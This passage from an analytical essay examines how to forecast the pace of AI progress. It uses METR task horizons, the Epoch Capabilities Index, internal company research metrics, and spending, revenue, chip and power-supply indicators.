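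The evidence is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, which by the same arithmetic means an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2 to 2.6. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because it said the material could help competitors, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

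Naam raises two further doubts. Much of Anthropic's gain came while it was catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also pays for staff and experiments, so this doesn't fully answer the economists.

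METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. Its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the investigation and were not confident in the conclusion.

### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their forecasts several times and have also changed the milestone they forecast. An "automated coder" is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

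| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all of them) |

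In 2025 the dates moved later, mainly because of a new forecasting model. According to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the model gave more weight to shortages of electricity and chips and to delays in building data centres. Kokotajlo also thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said many other people had also moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. He also expected real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society.

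In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier, but the method changed more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had become dissatisfied with task horizons because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up factor of 1 means programmers work no faster, so the forecasters subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, a factor of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

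The METR report then changed the dates dramatically. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had a model that gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
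| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they use much of the same data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR considered the employees' reports very weak evidence. The February 2027 date comes from the model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. That date moves later if the model must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

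The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people overreacted to the report and should have changed their minds months before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. The case for acceleration is much stronger with the unreleased models included.

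Unlike the receding dates of older technologies, these dates have moved in both directions. ITER's start date slipped one year per year, a rate of 1, for 18 years. The *AI 2027* group's dates moved about four years later in eight months, a rate of about 6, although this overstates the change because 2027 was never the group's median. Then Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, a rate of about −12. A steadily receding date suggests a bottleneck, but these jumps suggest that the forecasts depend heavily on a few uncertain measurements.

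## Capability measures as indicators

The *AI 2027* group's dates depend on measurements of three things: how long a task AI can complete, how well it scores across many benchmarks, and how much of AI research it does. Outside organisations measure the first two, but evidence on the third comes mostly from inside the AI companies.

| Measure | Who measures it | Sign of fast progress | Sign of slow progress |
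|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | METR | Doubling time under four months and still shrinking | Doubling time back at seven months or more |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Epoch AI, with internal versions at Anthropic and OpenAI | The yearly gain keeps growing | The yearly gain falls well below 14 points |
| Success on real research tasks | OpenAI | Long tasks succeed reliably | Success rates level off |
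| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | The share rises and research speeds up | The share rises but research doesn't speed up |

These thresholds come from past rates of progress, since nobody has agreed on a standard.

### METR's task horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Each model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

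*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% task horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of under three minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, so a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

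Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the measurement in January with a new set of tasks. The result depends heavily on the starting year:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
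| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first two figures have changed little since then. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives 188 and 129 days. The 89-day figure is less certain because it is based on the shortest period and the fewest models.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that the recent pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning could not keep expanding as quickly. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and developers reward what works. Developers could expand it very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

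### Readings above 16 hours

METR considers measured time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used in early 2026, because the set had too few long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the longest tasks in a set take people ten hours, there are only ten of them, and *b* is 1. A model that completes seven of them has a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. With eight successes the horizon is 40 hours, and with nine it is 90. One extra success can more than double the horizon, and all three horizons are longer than any task the model has attempted.

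In November 2026 METR published new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such results are also getting harder to obtain. According to The Information's account, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This task length, or horizon, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR estimates that the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. If tasks rated at 40 hours really take 20, the horizon is too high by a factor of two.

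A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. This is longer than January's figure of 89 days, but the two figures don't show a slowdown because they come from different tasks and models. They do rule out a return to a seven-month doubling time so far. However, none of the models matched people on open-ended work that needs judgement.

Suppose the horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, in late 2026. The table shows how it would grow with a doubling time of four or seven months:

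| Time from start | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 12 months | 8 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 24 months | 64 weeks | 10.8 weeks |

After two years, the horizon has grown 64-fold on one path, to more than a year of work, and about 11-fold on the other, to less than three months. After six months, the two paths differ by a factor of only 1.6, which is less than the effect of a single task in the ten-task example. A forecaster would need several models, and a set with enough long tasks, to tell the paths apart.

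An exponential trend can still stall later. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch calculates the ECI by giving each model one ability score and each benchmark one difficulty, then finding the values that best reproduce all the known results together. In simplified form, the expected result is

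score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the differences between scores matter and zero has no special meaning.

Epoch takes each model's best result on each benchmark and leaves out models with fewer than four results. It fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. Some results come from the models' developers, who may report only favorable ones.

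Epoch first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, separates reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from earlier ones. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the others. The first reasoning models also started nearly five points above the older trend.

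A steady gain of 14 points a year is evidence against a stall. It also differs from a takeoff, in which the yearly gain would keep growing, perhaps from 14 points to 20 and then 30. The ECI's growth rate changed once, in 2024, and then stayed roughly constant for two years. OpenAI's internal version has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch's figure but over a different period.

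The straight line hides multiplicative growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. By an estimate discussed below, a gain of 14 points requires about 8.6 times as much of it. The line is therefore not evidence that developers were adding a fixed amount of effort each year.

Records also come at irregular intervals. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data from the next two months beat it. By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. That could have looked like the start of a plateau, but it was within the 90% range that Epoch's method gives for the next record. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, at 166, compared with 165.3 for the trend line that day. Deliberate pauses in training or release could produce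 a similar gap.

The same line gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a range from 165.2 to 175.0. A model scoring above that range would have been evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest scorers in November, but Epoch changed its statistical method that month, so a fair comparison would require recalculating the line.

One number can also hide uneven abilities. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1, ranked slightly lower overall, has 167. If software engineering matters most for speeding up AI research, the overall leader is the wrong model to watch. Epoch also tested six models, including November's two leaders, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

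### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark becomes saturated when models solve nearly everything in it that they can solve. After that, scores can't show further progress. The ECI formula shows how this looks like a plateau. Take *a* as 0.2, and compare two benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 170:

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
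| 140 | 12% | Under 1% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |
| 170 | 98% | 50% |
| 180 | Over 99% | 88% |

The model's ability rises by ten points in each row. On the easier benchmark, the gain shrinks from 38 percentage points to 10 and then to less than 2. Someone watching only that benchmark would see an S-curve and might conclude that AI was near its limit, while scores on the harder benchmark were rising fastest. Conversely, a jump from 12% to 50% can look like a breakthrough when the model has improved at the same pace as before.

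AI models now saturate tests quickly. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data, and had saturated it fifteen months later. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes a yearly AI survey, found that models were saturating tests within months, though the tests were designed to last for years.

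Mistakes in a benchmark can cap scores below 100%. Epoch found errors in 43% of the easier problems and 40% of the hardest ones in the first version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. If every faulty problem rejected correct answers, a perfect model would have scored about 60%, and scores would have stopped rising there because of the answer key. Epoch now rescales the old results to allow for the errors.

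Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives two results for Astra, 62.7% with the test's neutral software and 99.9% with software that other developers couldn't use. Comparing an older score from the neutral software with a newer score from the other software would exaggerate progress.

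People can also mistake a narrow lead for slow progress. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote between two answers. With a 25-point gap, people would prefer the higher-rated model in about 54% of comparisons. The companies were close together, but all four could have been improving quickly.

Saturation also weakens the ECI. Most benchmarks are now too easy for the best models, so they do little to distinguish a model that scores 165 from one that scores 170. Epoch has to keep adding harder tests, and a new model's score is uncertain until there are enough of them.

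### OpenAI's research tasks

Work inside an AI company gives a more direct measure, because nobody has selected the tasks for being easy to grade. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises figures that OpenAI published in November on its coding agents:

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
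| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing a curve like METR's through each pair of success rates. The tasks are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the later one matches Naam's estimate of 16 minutes.

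These figures help explain why Naam and the AI companies describe the same period so differently. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in about seven months, a doubling time of five months, but the 80% horizon, which Naam looks at, grew by less than a third. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

Naam argues that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messier parts of a job. He also criticises forecasters who use ECI scores to estimate a task horizon for models that METR hasn't tested. The gap between METR's horizons and those implied by OpenAI's data supports him, though less strongly at 50% success than at 80%. At 50%, METR's figure of about a working week is some 18 times the 2 hours 15 minutes implied by OpenAI's data, but experts work faster on their own projects, which could explain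 most of that difference. It explains less of Naam's much larger gap at 80%, the success rate that matters more to an employer who can't check every result.

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The company's success rates understate progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks on which agents fail. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

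OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. But they attributed most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, and most thought they still chose what to investigate better than AI did.

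### Anthropic's index and the twofold test

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece, so a change in the models' rating method could be mistaken for a change in who leads the research.

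The share is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

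Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which tests whether progress has doubled in speed and stayed at that speed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on one of the company's technical reports, describes the method. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before.

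The choice of models strongly affects the ratio. Epoch's public scores allow a rough version of the test:

| Anthropic's models | Gain in a year |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 18 points |

The ratio is 1.7 if the data end with Fable 5, but 1.4 if they end with Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower. About three points of the gain came from catching up with OpenAI's best model, which is how one company can speed up while the line through the best models from all companies stays straight.

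Mowshowitz traces the estimates for Anthropic from at least 1.5 in a September report to 1.7 in a later one and 1.9 in November, which METR calculated with access to unreleased models. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimate is just below two and its range extends well to either side, so the numbers alone don't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. They also don't show that the faster pace will last.

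### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

AI can speed up research without starting a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. That would require better AI to improve the next generation by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

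They express this as a product of three quantities, which must be greater than 1:

return on research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

For the first quantity, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Both have been roughly tripling every year, so the ratio is about 1. For the third, they use 6.5, because the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

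They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required a total increase of more than ninefold.

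The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. Research also needs computing power, so it speeds up less than staff productivity does. Both problems suggest the true gain is below 9%, which strengthens the conclusion that feedback was not yet strong enough.

But 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If the first eight points had made no difference and the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of those eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell how the gain was distributed.

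The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple each year, the return on research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. The threshold would rise again if inputs grew faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for ruling out a takeoff.

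It also doesn't contradict METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. A company can accelerate for a while by combining better AI with more staff and chips. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues published in September on a different question, whether progress could keep speeding up without those additions.

They expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of model development until another part limits further progress. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can at most double the program's speed. A spurt could produce the twofold acceleration that Anthropic tests for and then fade.

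An acceleration could also stay limited to optimising code and other work that a computer can check. Benchmark scores and METR's software horizon would then rise sharply with little effect on the wider economy. Epoch's tests of real work and OpenAI's lower success rates on some kinds of research are consistent with this, but also with the early stage of a broad acceleration.

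## Spending, supply and use as indicators

Benchmark scores measure models that companies have already trained. Companies have to find the money, chips and electricity for a new model long before they can test it, so a shortage of any of these may be visible before progress slows.

### From expected revenue to capability

Companies build data centres because they expect revenue from them. Researchers then use the chips in these data centres for training and experiments, which produce more capable models. A loss of confidence among investors would affect capability only after it had reduced construction, and then training and experiments.

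| Step | Rough delay | What outsiders can see | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue to spending plans | 3–6 months | Accounts of listed companies, leaks about OpenAI | Revenue stops growing across the industry |
| Spending plans to working data centres | Months in an existing building, 1–3 years on a new site | Company forecasts, building permits, satellite photographs | Companies cancel orders because demand is weak |
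| Data centres to training and experiments | Weeks to months | Very little | Companies rent out chips they had meant to use for research |
| Training to a released model | 3–9 months | Benchmark scores | Yearly gains shrink |

The delays are rough estimates and add up to about one year at the shortest and more than four at the longest. Meta, for example, has committed to data centres in Texas and Louisiana whose leases begin in 2028 and 2029. An AI company that is short of money can slow down sooner by giving up computing power it rents for short periods.

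Progress can slow without a fall in spending. Suppose an industry starts with one million chips and buys two million more each year. Its stock triples to three million in the first year, then grows 67% to five million in the second and 40% to seven million in the third.

The Epoch Capabilities Index would gain about 14 points a year if the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms both tripled annually, according to the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use. If chip purchases stayed flat while algorithms improved at the same rate, the index would gain 10 to 11 points in the first year and about 9 in the second. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need chips to find better algorithms.

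### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips. According to figures compiled by the Financial Times, the four largest spenders planned about $725 billion for 2026 after their first-quarter results, up from $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists the forecasts they gave at three other times in the year, in billions of dollars:

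| Forecast made in | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | Over 140 (estimate) | Over 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's cut of $5 billion in October is the only clear reduction in the table. It reflected other companies' delays in delivering data-centre capacity to Microsoft, not weak demand. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. A spending cut is therefore not always a sign of lost confidence.

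The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and early statements about 2027 pointed to further increases. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027. That would be about 59% more than in 2026, when spending grew nearly 80%, though the bank may be counting more companies. Spending can therefore set a record every year while its growth rate falls.

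### Cash, debt and suppliers' money

Until recently these companies could easily pay for their data centres from their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025 their capital expenditure was 64% of their operating cash flow. A year later it was almost 100%, or $496.7 billion out of $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Spending had grown by 93% and operating cash flow by 24%. If both kept growing at those rates for two more years, spending would be about 2.4 times operating cash flow.

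Individual companies differ widely from the average. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays the Financial Times's figures for free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) in the third quarter. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, while Amazon had a deficit of $33.5 billion, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion. Meta's deficit was its first since it went public in 2012.

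The companies have made up the difference by cutting share buybacks and selling securities. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. Together with Microsoft, Amazon and the cloud company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds. Alphabet has also planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, with Meta's sale backed by the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

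Companies often borrow to build things that customers want, so borrowing alone isn't a warning sign. But it lets lenders influence how fast companies can build. A more worrying sign would be a bond sale that failed or succeeded only at a much higher interest rate. Falling share prices are weaker evidence. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, but this was partly because its search advertising grew slowly, and the company didn't change its spending forecast.

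Suppliers also finance their customers. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares in a separate sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Nvidia and Google, which sell computing equipment or services to AI companies, bought $10 billion each. This was about a quarter of the money raised in the two sales. Some of the money will probably return to the buyers as orders, which would make demand for chips look more independent than it is.

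### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's figures come from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so the company is legally responsible for them. OpenAI is privately held, and most of its figures come from leaks.

| | Anthropic (filed) | OpenAI (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
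| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth between those quarters | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

The Anthropic column combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from leaked audited accounts reported in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the loss comes from another unnamed source in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The second-quarter figure is calculated from the reported growth. The two companies have counted revenue differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

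Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If sustained, 47% a quarter would still mean nearly fivefold growth in a year. The earlier pace couldn't have lasted. Wiblin calculated in July that if Anthropic's growth that spring continued, its revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028.

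OpenAI's revenue seems to have stalled. Its annualized revenue, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cites unnamed sources.

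On 29 September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop*, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that was September's pace, OpenAI earned $5.8 billion that month, leaving $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August. Monthly revenue would have had to almost triple within weeks. A September pace of $50 billion fits the quarterly total much better, unless the sources meant something broader by "recurring revenue", such as signed contracts. Someone who compared the $70 billion with November's $50 billion would conclude that OpenAI's revenue had fallen sharply, when it had probably stayed flat.

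A stall in OpenAI's revenue is also weak evidence about the rest of the industry, because customers who move to a rival still pay for AI. Early testers disliked parts of GPT-6.2, and Google's new Neon model was gaining users. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI had released the GPT-6.2 models only on 17 November and had undercharged most subscribers for using them. Price cuts can also hide growth in use. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

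The two companies' combined revenue is a better indicator. In July Wiblin thought they were on track for an annualized total of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. If Anthropic grows by another 47% in the fourth quarter and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, their annualized total for the quarter will be about $150 billion. That growth would be slower than he expected but still very fast.

Even $200 billion in revenue would be small compared with the cost of the data centres. Wiblin estimated that about $600 billion of AI investment in 2026 would need to bring in about $600 billion of revenue a year, because chips have a limited life. Some of that can come from cloud customers and advertising, so the two AI companies don't have to earn all of it. Older chips may also stay in use longer than their owners planned, which would spread the cost over more years.

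A revenue stall wouldn't force OpenAI to stop spending immediately. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three more years at that rate. But it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, after first seeking $30 billion. Anthropic has less room to cut back because it has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. These contracts delay the effect of a revenue stall, but would make it more severe if the revenue never came.

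NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* points out that demand for chips would not necessarily collapse even if OpenAI had a long slowdown. High revenue also does not show that AI is approaching human-level ability, because a tool that only helps programmers could earn a great deal. Investors can also overpay for such a tool.

### Private money and public money

The American AI laboratories of the 1960s depended on ARPA and could lose most of their money if that one agency changed its policy. Anthropic's public share sale alone raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 800 times what DARPA had spent on its Strategic Computing Initiative by 1985, before adjusting for inflation.

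AI companies now also have paying customers, which the laboratories of the 1970s mostly lacked. No single official could cut off Anthropic's income from its customers, more than 11,900 of which had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

Private funders can still withdraw together, because four companies make most of the investment described here, watch the same markets and sell to many of the same customers. On 4 December, when news of OpenAI's stall spread, shares in the computing provider CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though a Senate hearing also contributed to Nvidia's fall. Public agencies in the 1970s withdrew funding for political and military reasons as well as poor results. Private investors are more likely to react to disappointing returns, as they did in the dot-com bust.

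### Chips, memory and electricity

The price of renting chips helps distinguish weak demand from short supply. Over ten years, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year. But Wiblin reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although newer and better chips were available. Anthropic also says in its filing that short-term computing is significantly more expensive than computing under its long-term contracts. Customers wanted more chips than suppliers could provide. If rents fell quickly while companies were still adding chips at the usual pace, demand would probably be weakening.

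Wiblin puts growth in available AI computing power at about threefold a year, but the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The rest has to come from better chips and from using a larger share of the machines for AI. If, for illustration, better chips add 40% a year and AI starts with a tenth of the machines' capacity, its share would have to grow by nearly 80% a year and would reach 100% in about four years. After that, computing power could grow by only about 70% a year unless manufacturers built the machines faster. Production can therefore keep up for years and then become a bottleneck.

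Processors also need fast memory chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of them. If memory is the bottleneck, making more processors doesn't help, so a forecaster should watch memory prices and contracts separately from Nvidia's sales.

Electricity takes longest to add. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grid connections can take years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically requested theirs about five years earlier. Data-centre developers can avoid part of the delay by generating electricity on site, but they then need turbines and fuel. Data centres with chips installed but no power to run them would be a clear warning of a supply problem.

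In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. It expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest limits. Epoch found that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes about six and a half years, so developers would reach that level around 2029, counting from GPT-4's training in 2022. Growth would probably slow after that, but it wouldn't have to stop.

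### Use by businesses

The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the Census Bureau's survey, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would use it in less than five years. A firm that occasionally drafts letters with AI counts the same in this figure as one that has automated a department.

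The effect on profits is also limited. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are based on managers' own judgements, and a company may be unable to separate AI's effect on profit from that of other changes.

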